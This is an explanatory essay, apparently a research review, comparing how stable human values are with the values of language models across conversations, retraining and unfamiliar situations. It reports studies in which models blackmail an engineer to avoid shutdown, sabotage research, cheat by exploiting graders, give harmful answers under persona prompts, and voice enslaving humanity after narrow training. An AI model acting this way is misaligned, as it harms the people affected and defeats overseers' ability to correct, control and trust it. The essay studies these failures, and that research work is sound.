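If this barrier helps to keep values stable, then motives should change more easily when something gets past it, as some drugs do. Some people with Parkinson's disease start to gamble compulsively within months of taking medicines that imitate dopamine, a chemical involved in reward, even though years of casino advertising had not had that effect. Many stop after they reduce the dose. Many are also distressed by what they are doing, so the drug may have changed their urges more than their values.

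People can't easily edit themselves either, and one reader of Byrnes's post suggested that this makes the inner source of approval hard to cheat. Another reader disagreed, reporting that they had replaced the imagined onlooker with a fictional character of their own choosing and now felt proud of selfish acts and hardly affected by the deaths of people they loved. One anonymous report proves very little, but if it is accurate, changing the imagined onlooker can alter a person's values considerably without any access to neurons, as Byrnes's theory also predicts.

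### What a deployed language model has instead

Innate machinery explains less of this stability than premise 2 requires. It probably explains why people keep caring about one another's pain and approval, and so remain open to moral influence throughout life, but it doesn't explain why a particular person's values stay much the same from 30 to 60. Much of that seems to come from habit, living among the same people, and the difficulty of changing a brain from outside. The migrant studies suggest that people's values would often have changed if the people around them had.

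A language model in everyday use has counterparts to some of these supports. Its weights are fixed, so it doesn't need a continuing reward to keep its values from drifting. Monitoring software and human reviewers can block its actions, as disapproving neighbours might, but the model learns nothing lasting from this unless a developer trains it on the result. The greatest difference is that a developer can improve or damage the values of every copy of a model with a single update, and can also restore an earlier version, which nobody can do for a person.

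| Explanation of human stability | What should happen if it is right | Counterpart in a deployed language model |
|---|---|---|
| Innate principles | The same judgments survive any change of company | Partial: a pretrained prior shapes post-training, but the model learned it and further training can alter it |
| Innate rewards that keep teaching | Concern for others and for their approval lasts, while the values attached to it may change | None: the reward stops when training stops, and fixed weights hold the values still instead |
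| Enforcement by other people | Values follow the people who enforce them | Partial: outside supervision can block behaviour, but changes no weights without retraining |
| Habit and self-image | Values follow what people believe about their own past | Partial: a trained persona gives the model consistent habits, usually without memories of its own conduct |
| Nobody can edit a brain | Motives change more easily when drugs or injury bypass experience | The opposite: anyone with the weights can edit them directly, or restore a saved copy |

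## Do language models' values hold across contexts as well as people's do?

A model's weights stay fixed while people use it, so researchers can test how stable its values are across contexts by changing the text around a question and seeing whether the answer changes.

### The first comparisons with people

In *Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives* (2023), Kovač, Sawayama and colleagues showed GPT-3.5 an encyclopedia paragraph about a type of music, such as jazz or gospel, before asking about its values. The type of music significantly affected its scores on nine of Schwartz's ten values. They also reported that such shifts were larger than the changes earlier studies had found in people over years of development. They concluded that a model is more like a collection of perspectives than an individual, and that the context brings out one of them.

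A year later, *Stick to your Role!* (Kovač, Portelas and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to 21 models. The researchers told a model to play a character, such as Gandalf. A second copy of the model played a user and started a short conversation about grammar, chess, history, a poem or a joke. After three more messages, the researchers asked one question from a standard values questionnaire. They asked each question separately, so that earlier answers couldn't influence later ones, and repeated this for 60 characters from Tolkien's books and 50 real people.

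The researchers measured rank-order stability between topics, for example by comparing how the characters ranked on tradition after a chat about chess with how they ranked after a joke. They averaged the results over all ten values and every pair of topics. The best model, Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, scored 0.43 with the fictional characters and 0.50 with the real people. For comparison, they cited two studies that followed people over time, which found 0.57 for children between 10 and 12 and 0.66 for adults between 20 and 28.

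The models had a much easier test, because only the topic changed for them, while the people had lived through years of growing up. The models were also playing well-known characters, whose values should be easier to tell apart than those of ordinary 10-year-olds. Kovač and colleagues therefore argue that a score above the human figure doesn't show that a model is steadier than a person, although a score below it does mean the model did worse on an easier test.

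The other main result is that Mixtral, when it played no character, ranked its own values in much the same order whatever the topic. Its score for this, called ipsative stability, was 0.84, compared with 0.66 and 0.59 for the two human samples. But most people would probably score well above 0.59 if researchers questioned them before and after a chat about chess.

Even the low rank-order scores are weaker evidence than they seem. The people in the human studies answered as themselves, whereas the 60 "individuals" in the Tolkien test were all one model playing different parts. The scores of 0.43 and 0.50 therefore mainly measure how well a model stays in character. The closest human equivalent would be one actor improvising 60 characters, and few actors could keep them all distinct.

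### A narrow and persistent centre

*Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger study that tested models without giving them famous characters to play. The researchers gave 106 models 242 questions from the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about their beliefs. They placed each question in 625 backgrounds, so each model answered about 150,000 questions. The backgrounds were all the combinations of four circumstances (economic pressure, social norms, risk to the community and social rank), each at one of five levels. The researchers converted the answers into scores on Schwartz's ten values and compared them with the scores of about 95,000 survey respondents.

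In the study, models' answers fluctuated around a persistent centre. The centres of most leading models are close together, at the edge of the human range. The nearest group of people, who care unusually strongly about excitement, power and independence, makes up only about a tenth of respondents. The backgrounds had the greatest effect on how much models valued power, excitement and pleasure, and little effect on how much they valued universalism and benevolence. This is encouraging because those two values are closest to what people usually mean by morality.

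Part of the evidence for fluctuation has little to do with values, however. Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 to guess which emoji belonged with a tweet, five times for each tweet. The guesses were inconsistent for more than half of the tweets, even at a setting that allows little randomness. The models also often repeated a wrong guess, which the researchers count as evidence of a persistent centre. But inconsistent guesses about whether a tweet belongs with a heart or a laughing face don't show that a model's values are unstable. The answers across the 625 backgrounds are much better evidence.

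For 11 of 21 representative models, answers varied less between backgrounds than they did among the people of any country in the survey. The claim that the centre is narrow also needs care, because the comparison is between variation within one model and variation among different people.

Suppose a village has ten people. Five always score 0.2 on tradition and five always score 0.8, so the standard deviation across the village is 0.3 even though nobody's score ever changes. A model that scores 0.4 in half of its backgrounds and 0.6 in the other half has a standard deviation of only 0.1. It looks three times as steady as the village even though it is less steady than every villager. To find out whether models are steadier than people, researchers would have to put the same person through many backgrounds too.

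The position of the centre is also uncertain, because Zhang and colleagues had five language models decide which values each survey question measures. All five linked a question about the importance of friends to excitement and conformity, which is odd because Schwartz's theory puts care for the people close to you under benevolence. The same scoring applied to people and models, so the two groups probably do differ, but perhaps not in the values the labels suggest.

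The study gives good evidence that models have characteristic tendencies that persist across many changes of background, but it doesn't show that they are hard to shift on purpose. In two small models, a prompt alone substantially shifted most of the ten values. One prompt raised Qwen2.5-7B's score for power from 0.44 to 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Do a model's values fit together?

People's values form a pattern. Someone who cares a lot about independence will probably also enjoy novelty and care less about conformity. Schwartz arranges values in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones on opposite sides. If a model's values were only a set of unrelated answers, they probably wouldn't show this pattern.

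In *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024) looked for the human circle of values in six models, including GPT-4 and Gemini Pro. Each model filled in a 57-question form 300 times under each of several instructions. The researchers arranged the model's values by how strongly they correlated and measured how far this arrangement was from the human circle, with 0 meaning a perfect match. With plain instructions, the models scored between 0.42 and 0.92. When told to answer as a person who held one particular value, such as protecting nature, they improved to between 0.10 and 0.23. The instruction mentioned only one value, but the models also rated compatible values highly and conflicting values low.

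Rozen and colleagues conclude that models can imitate a population of individuals with coherent priorities, but can't be treated as such individuals themselves. The evidence for the imitation is stronger. The test relies on correlations between values, which depend on differences between respondents. A model with perfectly stable values would give the same answers all 300 times, so it would fail the test because its answers didn't vary. Some models' answers did vary very little between runs. Others gave conflicting answers to questions about the same value, which is real incoherence.

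These models date from 2024 or earlier. The results show that they had learned how human values relate to one another, but a model can use that knowledge to play a traditionalist or a rebel without holding either one's values.

### Losing a role and losing the default

*The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) points out that most research on personas tests whether a model keeps up a role it has been told to play, rather than whether its default persona changes. An assistant told to play a ruthless banker may gradually become polite and cautious again. It has then failed to stay in its role, but only by returning to its usual values.

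When Kovač and colleagues let some of Mixtral's conversations run for 43 messages instead of three, its rank-order stability with Tolkien's characters fell from 0.42 to 0.15, but its ipsative stability hardly changed. The characters seem to have drifted toward similar priorities, which made it harder to rank them consistently against one another, although each character's own ranking of values stayed much the same across topics. The researchers suspect that training models to be assistants causes this drift. The drift is a problem for people who use a model to simulate a crowd, but it is reassuring if the worry is that a role will permanently displace the assistant.

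Models can also drift from their default persona. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes experiments on three open-weight models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers recorded internal activity while the models played 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. The roles differed mainly in how closely they resembled the default assistant, so the researchers could measure how far a model had moved from its default at any point in a conversation.

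They then had other AI models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The models stayed close to the default when the subject was coding or writing, but moved well away from it when users discussed emotional problems or pressed them about their own nature. In one conversation, a user became convinced that they were developing a new theory of AI sentience and mentioned that their family was worried. Qwen replied, "You are a pioneer of the new kind of mind".

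The experiments suggest that the model's persona shifts mainly in response to what the user has just said, rather than gradually wearing out as the word "drift" implies. The user's latest message accounted for between 53% and 77% of the variation in where the persona would be in the next reply, but it predicted very little of how far the persona would move from its previous position. Long emotional conversations take the model far from its default because they contain many messages that draw it away.

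The model can therefore recover within the same conversation. In one test, the researchers told Qwen to play an information broker involved in insider trading, and it readily gave unethical advice. After a series of ordinary requests for explanations, its activity returned to the normal range. It then refused half the time when the user asked how to get a fake passport. Starting a new conversation also removes the influence of the old one, unless the system stores memories. People recover less easily. Some participants whom Strandberg and colleagues misled about their own political answers still held the new opinions a week later.

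Distance from the default measures a model's internal activity, which could shift somewhat without any change in the model's values. For example, an angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant, but a model playing the demon gives more harmful answers. Still, the further a model was from the default after one message, the more likely it generally was to answer a harmful question in the next (the correlations were between 0.39 and 0.52). When the researchers kept the models' activity within its usual range, harmful answers to prompts designed to exploit personas fell by nearly 60%, and performance on tests of other abilities did not decline.

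Models can also influence each other. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had models debate controversial topics for 20 turns. When a model debated a copy of itself, the conversation settled into a manner typical of that model. When two different models debated, each moved toward the other's manner, but to different degrees. Claude Haiku 4.5 influenced its partners strongly and changed relatively little, while GPT-4.1 nano changed easily. Much of what spread was style, such as a habit of commenting on the conversation, so the study is better evidence about models' habits than about their values.

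### From questionnaires to conduct

A model may describe its values consistently and still not act on them. Kovač and colleagues gave their models three small tests of behaviour, again in character. In one, the model decided how many of ten coins to give each of 100 beggars. In another, it found a bag with the owner's name on it and chose whether to steal or return it. In the third, it planned a schedule, including how much time to spend on religious practice. The best rank-order stability was 0.68 for religion, 0.31 for donations and only 0.16 for stealing. Characters who scored higher on benevolence tended to give more coins, but even in the best model the correlation was below 0.3.

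People's questionnaire answers, like models', predict their choices poorly. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave ten models and 47 Americans a values questionnaire and a set of real problems from Reddit, each with four possible actions reflecting different values. The correlation between stated values and those reflected in the chosen actions was 0.41 for people and 0.32 for the models. With only ten values to correlate, a difference this small is very weak evidence that people are more consistent.

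Models seem more consistent when they make choices than when they describe themselves. When Huang and colleagues reworded their instructions in five ways, the models' questionnaire scores changed by about 9% on average, but how often they chose each value changed by only 2.5%. *GYROval* (2026) cites another study with a similar result. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement across five contexts, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.76 for the priorities shown by its choices and 0.55 for the priorities it stated. GPT-4o scored 0.69 and 0.63. Questionnaires may therefore make models look less stable than they are.

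However, a model gives up nothing by choosing an option on a test, so choosing to give an imaginary beggar ten coins shows little generosity. Answering a request for dangerous information is closer to real conduct, because the answer can do harm. *The Assistant Axis* reports that the three models it tested gave harmful answers to between 0.5% and 4.5% of such requests when asked directly. When a prompt first told them to adopt a persona likely to help, the figure rose to between 65% and 89%.

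That is a severe failure of stability across contexts. Milgram's participants also did things they would normally refuse to do when the situation changed. But the two rates can't be compared directly, because Milgram's volunteers faced an experimenter who insisted that they continue, while the models faced prompts written specifically to defeat their training. People can also usually pretend to be someone without doing what that person would do, which these models often failed to manage. A person playing an extremist in a drama class, for example, would be unlikely to hand out working instructions for an attack.

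### Comparing models and people fairly

A fair comparison would give people and models the same questions and change the context in the same way for both. Huang and colleagues came closest, and they found that people can be inconsistent. When the same problem appeared twice in one session with the options reordered, people chose the same action only 69% of the time.

The ten models chose values in almost exactly the same proportions, with correlations of at least 0.99, whereas the correlations between individual people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98. But each model answered thousands of questions and each person answered about 110, so chance affected the people's results far more. Some of the actions may also have been better advice, whatever value they were meant to express. Agreement among the models also doesn't show that any of them would give the same answer to the same problem twice.

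In *Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems*, Lee (2026) asked eight models, most of them small, to choose between pairs of values in situations such as a medical decision or a military crisis. When Lee repeated some of the questions three to four weeks later, the models made the same choice between 92% and 99% of the time. They look far more consistent than the people did, mostly because a fixed model with its randomness turned down gives the same output for the same input.

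Lee's other test is more informative. Each model faced every choice five times and invented a new story to fit it each time. Depending on the model, all five answers agreed in only 57% to 69% of cases, which sounds much worse than people's consistency. However, a single different answer is enough to spoil a set of five. When five answers to a two-way choice don't all agree, either one or two of them must differ from the majority. So for the most consistent model, the share of answers that departed from its usual choice was at least

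31% × 1/5 ≈ 6%,

and for the least consistent model it was at most

43% × 2/5 ≈ 17%.

Keswani and colleagues found that people departed from their usual choice of kidney patient between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the case. The ranges are similar, but the tests differed. The models got a new story each time, while people saw the same patients again, which could make the models look less consistent. But many of the choices in Lee's test were lopsided, such as one between everyone's welfare and personal power. That could make the models look more consistent, since people are also more consistent when a choice is easy.

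Some changes of context should affect an answer. A person might reasonably give security more weight in a war than in a classroom. In Lee's military scenarios, six of the eight models put security above every other value, and Grok 4.1 Fast chose power in 66% of the choices that included it, compared with 43% overall. Switching from chess to poetry, as Kovač and colleagues did, gives nobody a reason to change their values, so it is a better test of instability than the changes used by Lee or by Zhang and colleagues.

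Newer models are not clearly steadier. Zhang and colleagues found that answers became more tightly clustered from GPT-2 to GPT-5. But answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, two of the newest models they tested, varied more between backgrounds than those from any other model they listed (0.45 and 0.48, compared with 0.15 for GPT-5). They measured this variation on a two-dimensional map that can distort distances. A model whose answers depend more on whether someone is poor or in danger would also vary more, and that might be a strength.

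Developers have since released more capable models than any of these, and none of the comparisons with people includes them. Kovač and colleagues' test compares how much models' answers change when the topic of conversation changes with how much people's answers change over eight years. It would be easy to make fair. Researchers could have people and current models chat about chess or poetry, answer the same questionnaire as themselves, and repeat it after a different chat. Testing the people would take an afternoon.

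## Do values learned by language models survive further training?

Developers often retrain a model to add skills, adapt it to a customer's work or fix behavior that annoys users, usually without intending to alter its values. Researchers have measured how such retraining affects those values.

### When a model's stances form

Post-training has several stages, so it offers an early test. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed four models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families, with 3 to 8 billion weights each. At many points during post-training, they asked each model 550 questions, such as whether to stop immigration, on 11 topics. GPT-4o then classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

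Supervised training changed the models' stances quickly. Within the first tenth of training, WildChat, a collection of real people's conversations with an older chatbot, made the smallest Llama model 38 percentage points more likely to be neutral about immigration. Alpaca, a collection of machine-written tasks, made the same model 15 points more likely to be supportive. The collections' creators wanted to teach models to follow instructions, not to have views on immigration, but the models learned the slant of the examples: 72% of the relevant ones in WildChat were neutral, and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive.

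The models then went through preference training, in which a model sees two answers to the same request and learns to favour the one that raters preferred. With two popular datasets, this changed the models' stances much less. Bhatia and colleagues call the change minimal, which is a little too strong, because one training method made supportive answers about climate change 27 points more likely, a bigger shift than Alpaca had produced on immigration. Still, most of the shifts were small. The researchers think this is because the two answers in a pair usually differ in style or length but express much the same values, so the model can learn little about values from them.

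To check this, they created 9,453 pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. The result now depended on the training method. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. When the preferred answers supported immigration, DPO raised the small Llama model's support for it by 53 points. When they opposed it, the model's earlier training limited the change, so it moved only part of the way and did not usually express opposition.

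With proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the model's stance on immigration moved by two points at most. PPO trains a model to maximise

reward − β × (distance from the starting model),

where β sets the penalty for departing from the starting model's behaviour. When the researchers lowered β, stances could change more. The penalty therefore does some of the work that people attribute to innate machinery, but it belongs to the training procedure and not to the model. The next developer can leave it out.

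These are opinions on public questions, and opinions can change while the values behind them stay the same. But Bhatia and colleagues cite a 2026 post by Engels and colleagues, who found a similar pattern in the safety behaviour of Google's Gemini models.

### Compassion for animals

In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) tested a deliberately taught value, compassion for animals. They started with a version of Llama 3.1 8B that had learned it from 3,000 synthetic documents during midtraining. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) explains how to write documents of this kind. The documents describe considerate treatment leading to better results in many fields, but contain no instructions to care about animals.

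The researchers then trained one copy on 5,000 examples of general helpfulness, such as brainstorming and summarising, and another on 5,000 programming examples. An AI judge scored the models' answers to 30 questions involving animals. The original model scored 60.2% and the helpfulness-trained copy scored 35.7%. The coding-trained copy scored 65.2%, which was not reliably different from the original's score.

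One question came from a farmer who was thinking of culling wild horses. The helpfulness-trained model discussed permits, fencing and the cost per head. The coding-trained model agreed that culling might work fastest, but also mentioned that it is hard to kill the horses humanely and suggested fertility control or relocation.

The damage extended to other languages, although all the further training was in English. On questions in those languages, the copy trained for helpfulness scored 22.9%, compared with 38.6% for the original.

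Training on coding did more harm when it used reinforcement learning. After only 1,500 examples, the score on the English questions fell from 60.2% to 30.3% with coding and to 15.4% with helpfulness. The gap between the two is hard to interpret because they used different graders as well as different tasks.

Seawell and colleagues suggest that helpfulness training interferes with compassion because both draw on the same parts of the model, while programming mostly uses others, but they did not examine the model's internals to check. The helpfulness examples, which contained known errors, may also have made the model worse in general, since its score on the test's control questions fell from 56% to 22%. The study is good evidence that a little innocuous training can weaken a value learned in midtraining, but weaker evidence that helpfulness itself caused the change.

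### What a model reads about AI

Values might last longer if a model learned them earlier. AI researchers call a system aligned if it acts as people intend, whereas a misaligned one might deceive people or seize power. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained four models with 6.9 billion weights each and varied the material about AI in their training text. One model was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same kind of text with most mentions of AI removed. For the other two, about 1% of the text consisted of synthetic articles, stories and lectures about AI systems facing a hard choice. The AI chose well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

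The researchers then gave the models 4,174 questions with two possible actions each. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make the successor loyal either to the developers' goals or to its own. The synthetic documents covered scenarios like those in about two-thirds of the questions, and the researchers left scenarios like the rest out of the documents. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action. The last column shows how often it did so after identical post-training, when prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless.

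| What the model read about AI | Familiar scenarios | Held-back scenarios | Familiar scenarios, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Almost nothing | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Extra documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Extra documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% | 9% |

Training on documents about aligned AI had a large effect, and much of it survived post-training. The gap between the model trained on those documents and the one trained on ordinary text was 36 points before post-training and 25 points after.

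More puzzlingly, the model trained on documents about misaligned AI behaved better after post-training than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that exposure to bad behaviour in pretraining may make it easier to train out. But when they added such documents only in the last 1% of pretraining, the model still chose the misaligned action 43% of the time after post-training. What a model learns in pretraining can therefore have lasting effects, but not always in the expected direction.

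A model can also do well without these documents. OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, which are about the same size and were trained by other developers, chose the misaligned action 8% and 13% of the time with the same prompt. Picking the better of two described actions is also very different from behaving well while doing actual work.

### Do models spring back?

One theory predicts that further training will undo post-training even if the new material is harmless. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, compare a model to two springs joined end to end. When someone pulls on them, the stiff spring stretches a little and the loose one stretches a lot. Pretraining is the stiff spring because it involves so much more data. Roughly, when new training disturbs a model,

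(size of dataset) × (loss of fit to that dataset)

should be the same for both datasets. In the models of Tice and colleagues, pretraining used about 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and supervised post-training about 4 billion, a ratio of 125 to 1. Anything that slightly disturbed what a model had learned in pretraining should then disturb what it learned in post-training about 125 times as much.

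Ji and colleagues tested this by saving copies of a model at several points during supervised training, then training later copies on earlier copies' answers and earlier copies on later copies' answers. Training later copies on earlier answers was always easier, although in one comparison the errors were almost the same, at 0.1719 for that direction and 0.1721 for the other.

They also trained models on up to 10,000 safe answers, then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models that had seen the most safe answers lost their good behaviour fastest at first, and then the decline slowed. The decline was steeper in larger models (among sizes of 0.5, 4 and 7 billion weights) and in models with more pretraining. However, a model that starts out safer has more good behaviour to lose, and unsafe examples teach unsafe behaviour directly. The slowdown fits the theory, but most training changes a model more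 slowly once it has learned what the examples teach.

Harmless material makes a better test because it doesn't push the model in any particular moral direction. Tice and colleagues trained their finished models on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python programming. All the models kept roughly the misalignment rates they had after post-training. An early draft of the paper reported that some models slid back, but this result did not hold when the researchers repeated the test with more data.

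However, Seawell and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Qi and colleagues in which even ordinary datasets weakened models' safety training, and ten examples designed to do harm were enough to compromise it. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) suggests that results may be mixed because examples far from what the aligned model would have written do the most to pull it back toward its behavior before alignment. If so, the choice of examples may matter as much as their number.

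### The case that later training matters more

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, tests the approach of Tice and colleagues on a model about the size of o4-mini, a reasoning model OpenAI released in 2025. It compares three versions of the model: one trained on 230,000 of the documents about aligned AI, one trained on as many about misaligned AI, and one trained on neither. OpenAI then trained all three to reason about mathematics, code and other problems, without any safety training that might hide the effect of the documents.

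On the multiple-choice questions, the versions differed in the expected order, but by less than in the smaller models. In more realistic conversations, the two versions that had read documents mostly scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the third. The one that had read about misaligned AI did better on a test of concern for people's long-term wellbeing, but worse on a test of whether a model will resort to blackmail. When the models worked as agents, for instance on programming tasks they could pass only by cheating, the versions did not differ significantly on average.

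Post-training didn't completely erase the documents' effect, since some difference remained on the familiar questions. The effect seems to have been narrow, too. OpenAI also used far fewer documents than Tice and colleagues did, and used them only in midtraining.

In *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, argues that post-training matters far more than pretraining. The group notes that the internet is full of stories about murderous robots, yet Claude doesn't behave like one. Claude does seem to share its developer's interest in altruism and animal rights, though most people who write online care less about them. The group also cites a 2025 experiment by Hu and colleagues, in which Claude cheated more on tasks after reading fake documents that described it as a cheat. Most kinds of further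 training that addressed the model's behaviour sharply reduced the cheating.

Bhatia and colleagues' results and OpenAI's test support this view. The main evidence against it is the 25-point gap that Tice and colleagues found after identical post-training. But their post-training included no reinforcement learning on hard problems, which is the part the AI Futures Project expects to matter most.

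The objection eases the worry that models will pick up bad values from science fiction, but it is less reassuring about whether their values are stable. If a relatively small amount of post-training can override what a model learned from most of the internet, the next developer's training can probably override the post-training.

### Does a learned prior work like an innate one?

A prior here means whatever a learner brings to new evidence. The young monkeys that learned to fear snakes but not flowers had an innate one. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) shows that midtraining can give a model a similar prior, but that this prior is easily lost.

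Researchers invented a world in which an AI dispatcher assigns crews to trading voyages. Some models read documents about dispatchers who follow a charter that gives work to qualified crews who have had little of it. Others read about dispatchers who pick the cheapest crew. All the models then learned the job from the same 8,192 examples, in which both policies led to the same choice. The researchers then tested them on cases where the policies conflicted. The largest model, with about 110 billion weights, followed the charter 90% of the time if it had read about the charter, and chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time if it had read about dispatchers who did so. Since the examples were the same, the difference came from the documents the model had read beforehand.

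The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the opposite policy. The charter-trained model now followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the profit-trained model chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time. The other 8,028 examples fitted both policies, so only these 164 favoured one over the other, which makes their large effect less surprising. But they still outweighed documents totalling 190 million tokens.

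The monkeys' prior held up better than the model's, since even seeing an adult terrified of flowers didn't teach them to fear flowers. The model's prior determined how the model interpreted ambiguous training, but it did little to resist clear training in the other direction. Nobody knows how many more flower videos it would have taken to change the monkeys, so the difference may be one of degree.

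Even after the 164 examples, the charter-trained model described the charter correctly and endorsed it about as often as before. Anyone who checked its values by asking about them would have missed the change. In a separate reinforcement learning experiment, a model sometimes quoted the charter in its reasoning and then picked the cheapest crew anyway.

A learned prior is also stored in the same weights that further training changes, so it can't restore a model's values the way the lifelong rewards in Byrnes's theory might restore a person's. It therefore seems to substitute partly for innate learning biases but not for innate rewards.

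### Emergent misalignment

The most dramatic failures come from training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o to write code with security holes. According to Nature Asia, the trained model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. When asked for philosophical reflections, it sometimes replied that AI should enslave humanity. The researchers call this emergent misalignment and also found it in other models, including Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

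Training on data other than code can have the same effect. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes research in which bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports produced it in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models. An addition to the weights that could push a model's internal activity in only one direction was enough. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) mentions that even training on unusual aesthetic preferences can produce the effect.

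The best current explanation for why training on bad code leads models to talk of enslaving people is that it changes which persona the model presents. If the new examples show the assistant quietly giving people dangerous code, a malicious character fits them better than a kind one with a strange gap in its ethics. *An Emergent Mirage* discusses studies from 2025 that support this. One found patterns of activity inside models that correspond to misaligned personas, and activity associated with a toxic persona was the strongest predictor of emergent misalignment. Another found that models switch abruptly from aligned to misaligned behaviour.

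If this explanation is right, changing what the bad behaviour implies about the assistant should prevent the spread. Inoculation prompting does this by telling the model during training that the behaviour is acceptable in this case. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) found that it prevented emergent misalignment in models learning to cheat at programming tasks by exploiting the grader. They also tried to get the same protection in advance with midtraining documents that portrayed such cheating as acceptable. The models came to describe cheating favourably, but this change in their stated beliefs did not stop them from becoming broadly misaligned once they had learned to cheat.

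Good examples in pretraining did not help either. When Tice and colleagues trained their four models on the bad advice, all of them became misaligned, including the one pretrained on a lot of text about aligned AI. When that model was asked what it would do as ruler of the world, its answer included "absolute censorship to limit cultural and political diversity".

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal activity on a question before the narrow training could predict how aligned its answer would be afterwards. So how misalignment spreads seems to depend partly on tendencies the model already had.

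The change is also partly reversible. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training on risky financial advice raised Llama 3.3 70B's rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. The researchers had earlier found a direction in the original model's activity that corresponds to honesty. Shifting the retrained model's activity along that direction cut the rate to 24.2% or 20.8%, depending on the method, and made the model more honest on a separate test than it had been before the retraining. The model apparently still represented honesty much as before, but that representation had less influence on its answers.

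### The nearest human experience

Nothing in human life closely matches retraining a model's weights. Drugs that imitate dopamine can change what a person wants without persuading them, but they don't work through examples. Fine-tuning is more like practice, because the model produces or imitates thousands of answers and the procedure adjusts it until its behavior fits the training objective.

Harmless fine-tuning most resembles training for a job, and people's values seem fairly stable through that. In research on people entering new settings, values changed less clearly among police recruits and students than among migrants. If a short course halved a new programmer's concern for animals, everyone who knew them would be surprised. But the results for models are mixed too, since Tice and colleagues' models kept their tendencies through 728 million tokens of extra training.

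The closest human parallel to narrow training on bad behaviour is probably life in a gang or cult that rewards one kind of conduct and keeps other influences out. People sometimes leave such groups with different values. But someone who learned only to write unsafe code would be unlikely to start recommending the enslavement of humanity, so models seem less stable in this respect.

The difference need not come from innate moral machinery. A man whose employer teaches him to cheat customers still goes home to a family that expects honesty, and he can tell himself that cheating is just part of the job. He can also object or resign. A model in training usually sees only the new examples, and training changes its weights even if its earlier values would have led it to refuse. Inoculation prompting gives the model something like the man's excuse, and it works without adding any innate drive. Developers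 could also mix examples of ordinary honest conduct into the narrow training, to serve a purpose like that of the man's family. If that protected a model's values as well as a normal life protects a person's, much of the human advantage would come from the variety of people's experience.

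## Do learned values carry over to situations unlike the training?

A value can survive retraining and still fail in a situation the training examples never covered. Any set of examples fits many dispositions, and a learner may pick up one its teachers didn't intend.

Suppose a hospital trains an assistant to handle requests for medical records, using 500 examples. In some, a doctor at the hospital asks for the file of a patient who has agreed to share it, and the assistant should hand it over. In the rest, an outsider asks without the patient's agreement, and the assistant should refuse. The assistant could learn either of these rules:

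- Share a file only with people the patient has approved.
- Share a file only with people who work at the hospital.

Both rules give the right answer in all 500 examples, so the examples favour neither, and another 5,000 of the same kind wouldn't either. But if a hospital porter asks for his neighbour's file, the assistant refuses under the first rule and hands it over under the second. An assistant that had learned the second rule would have a stable disposition that the hospital didn't want. It would hand over the file however the porter worded his request, and might well keep doing so after harmless retraining.

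### Teaching reasons as well as actions

More varied examples would help, but no developer can anticipate every situation. Another approach is to teach the model why an answer is right. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried this at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

Kutasov and colleagues started from a known failure in which Claude 4 models, working as office agents in fictional tests, sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Nearly all the models' safety training had consisted of ordinary chat, without tools such as e-mail. The researchers think that in this unfamiliar setting the models fell back on what they had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave in stories. This explanation fits a result from one of the tests, where Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

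The researchers then trained copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of examples and measured how often each copy blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime.

| Extra training | Amount of text | Average rate of misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Resisting temptations like those in the tests | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with more ethical reasoning | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
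| More examples with ethical reasoning | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advising users who face a dilemma | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

Surprisingly, training the model on about 10,000 examples of an assistant turning down nearly the same temptation (second row) improved its behaviour only a little. In the third row's examples, the assistant made the same decision but was more likely to discuss the ethics of what it was doing.

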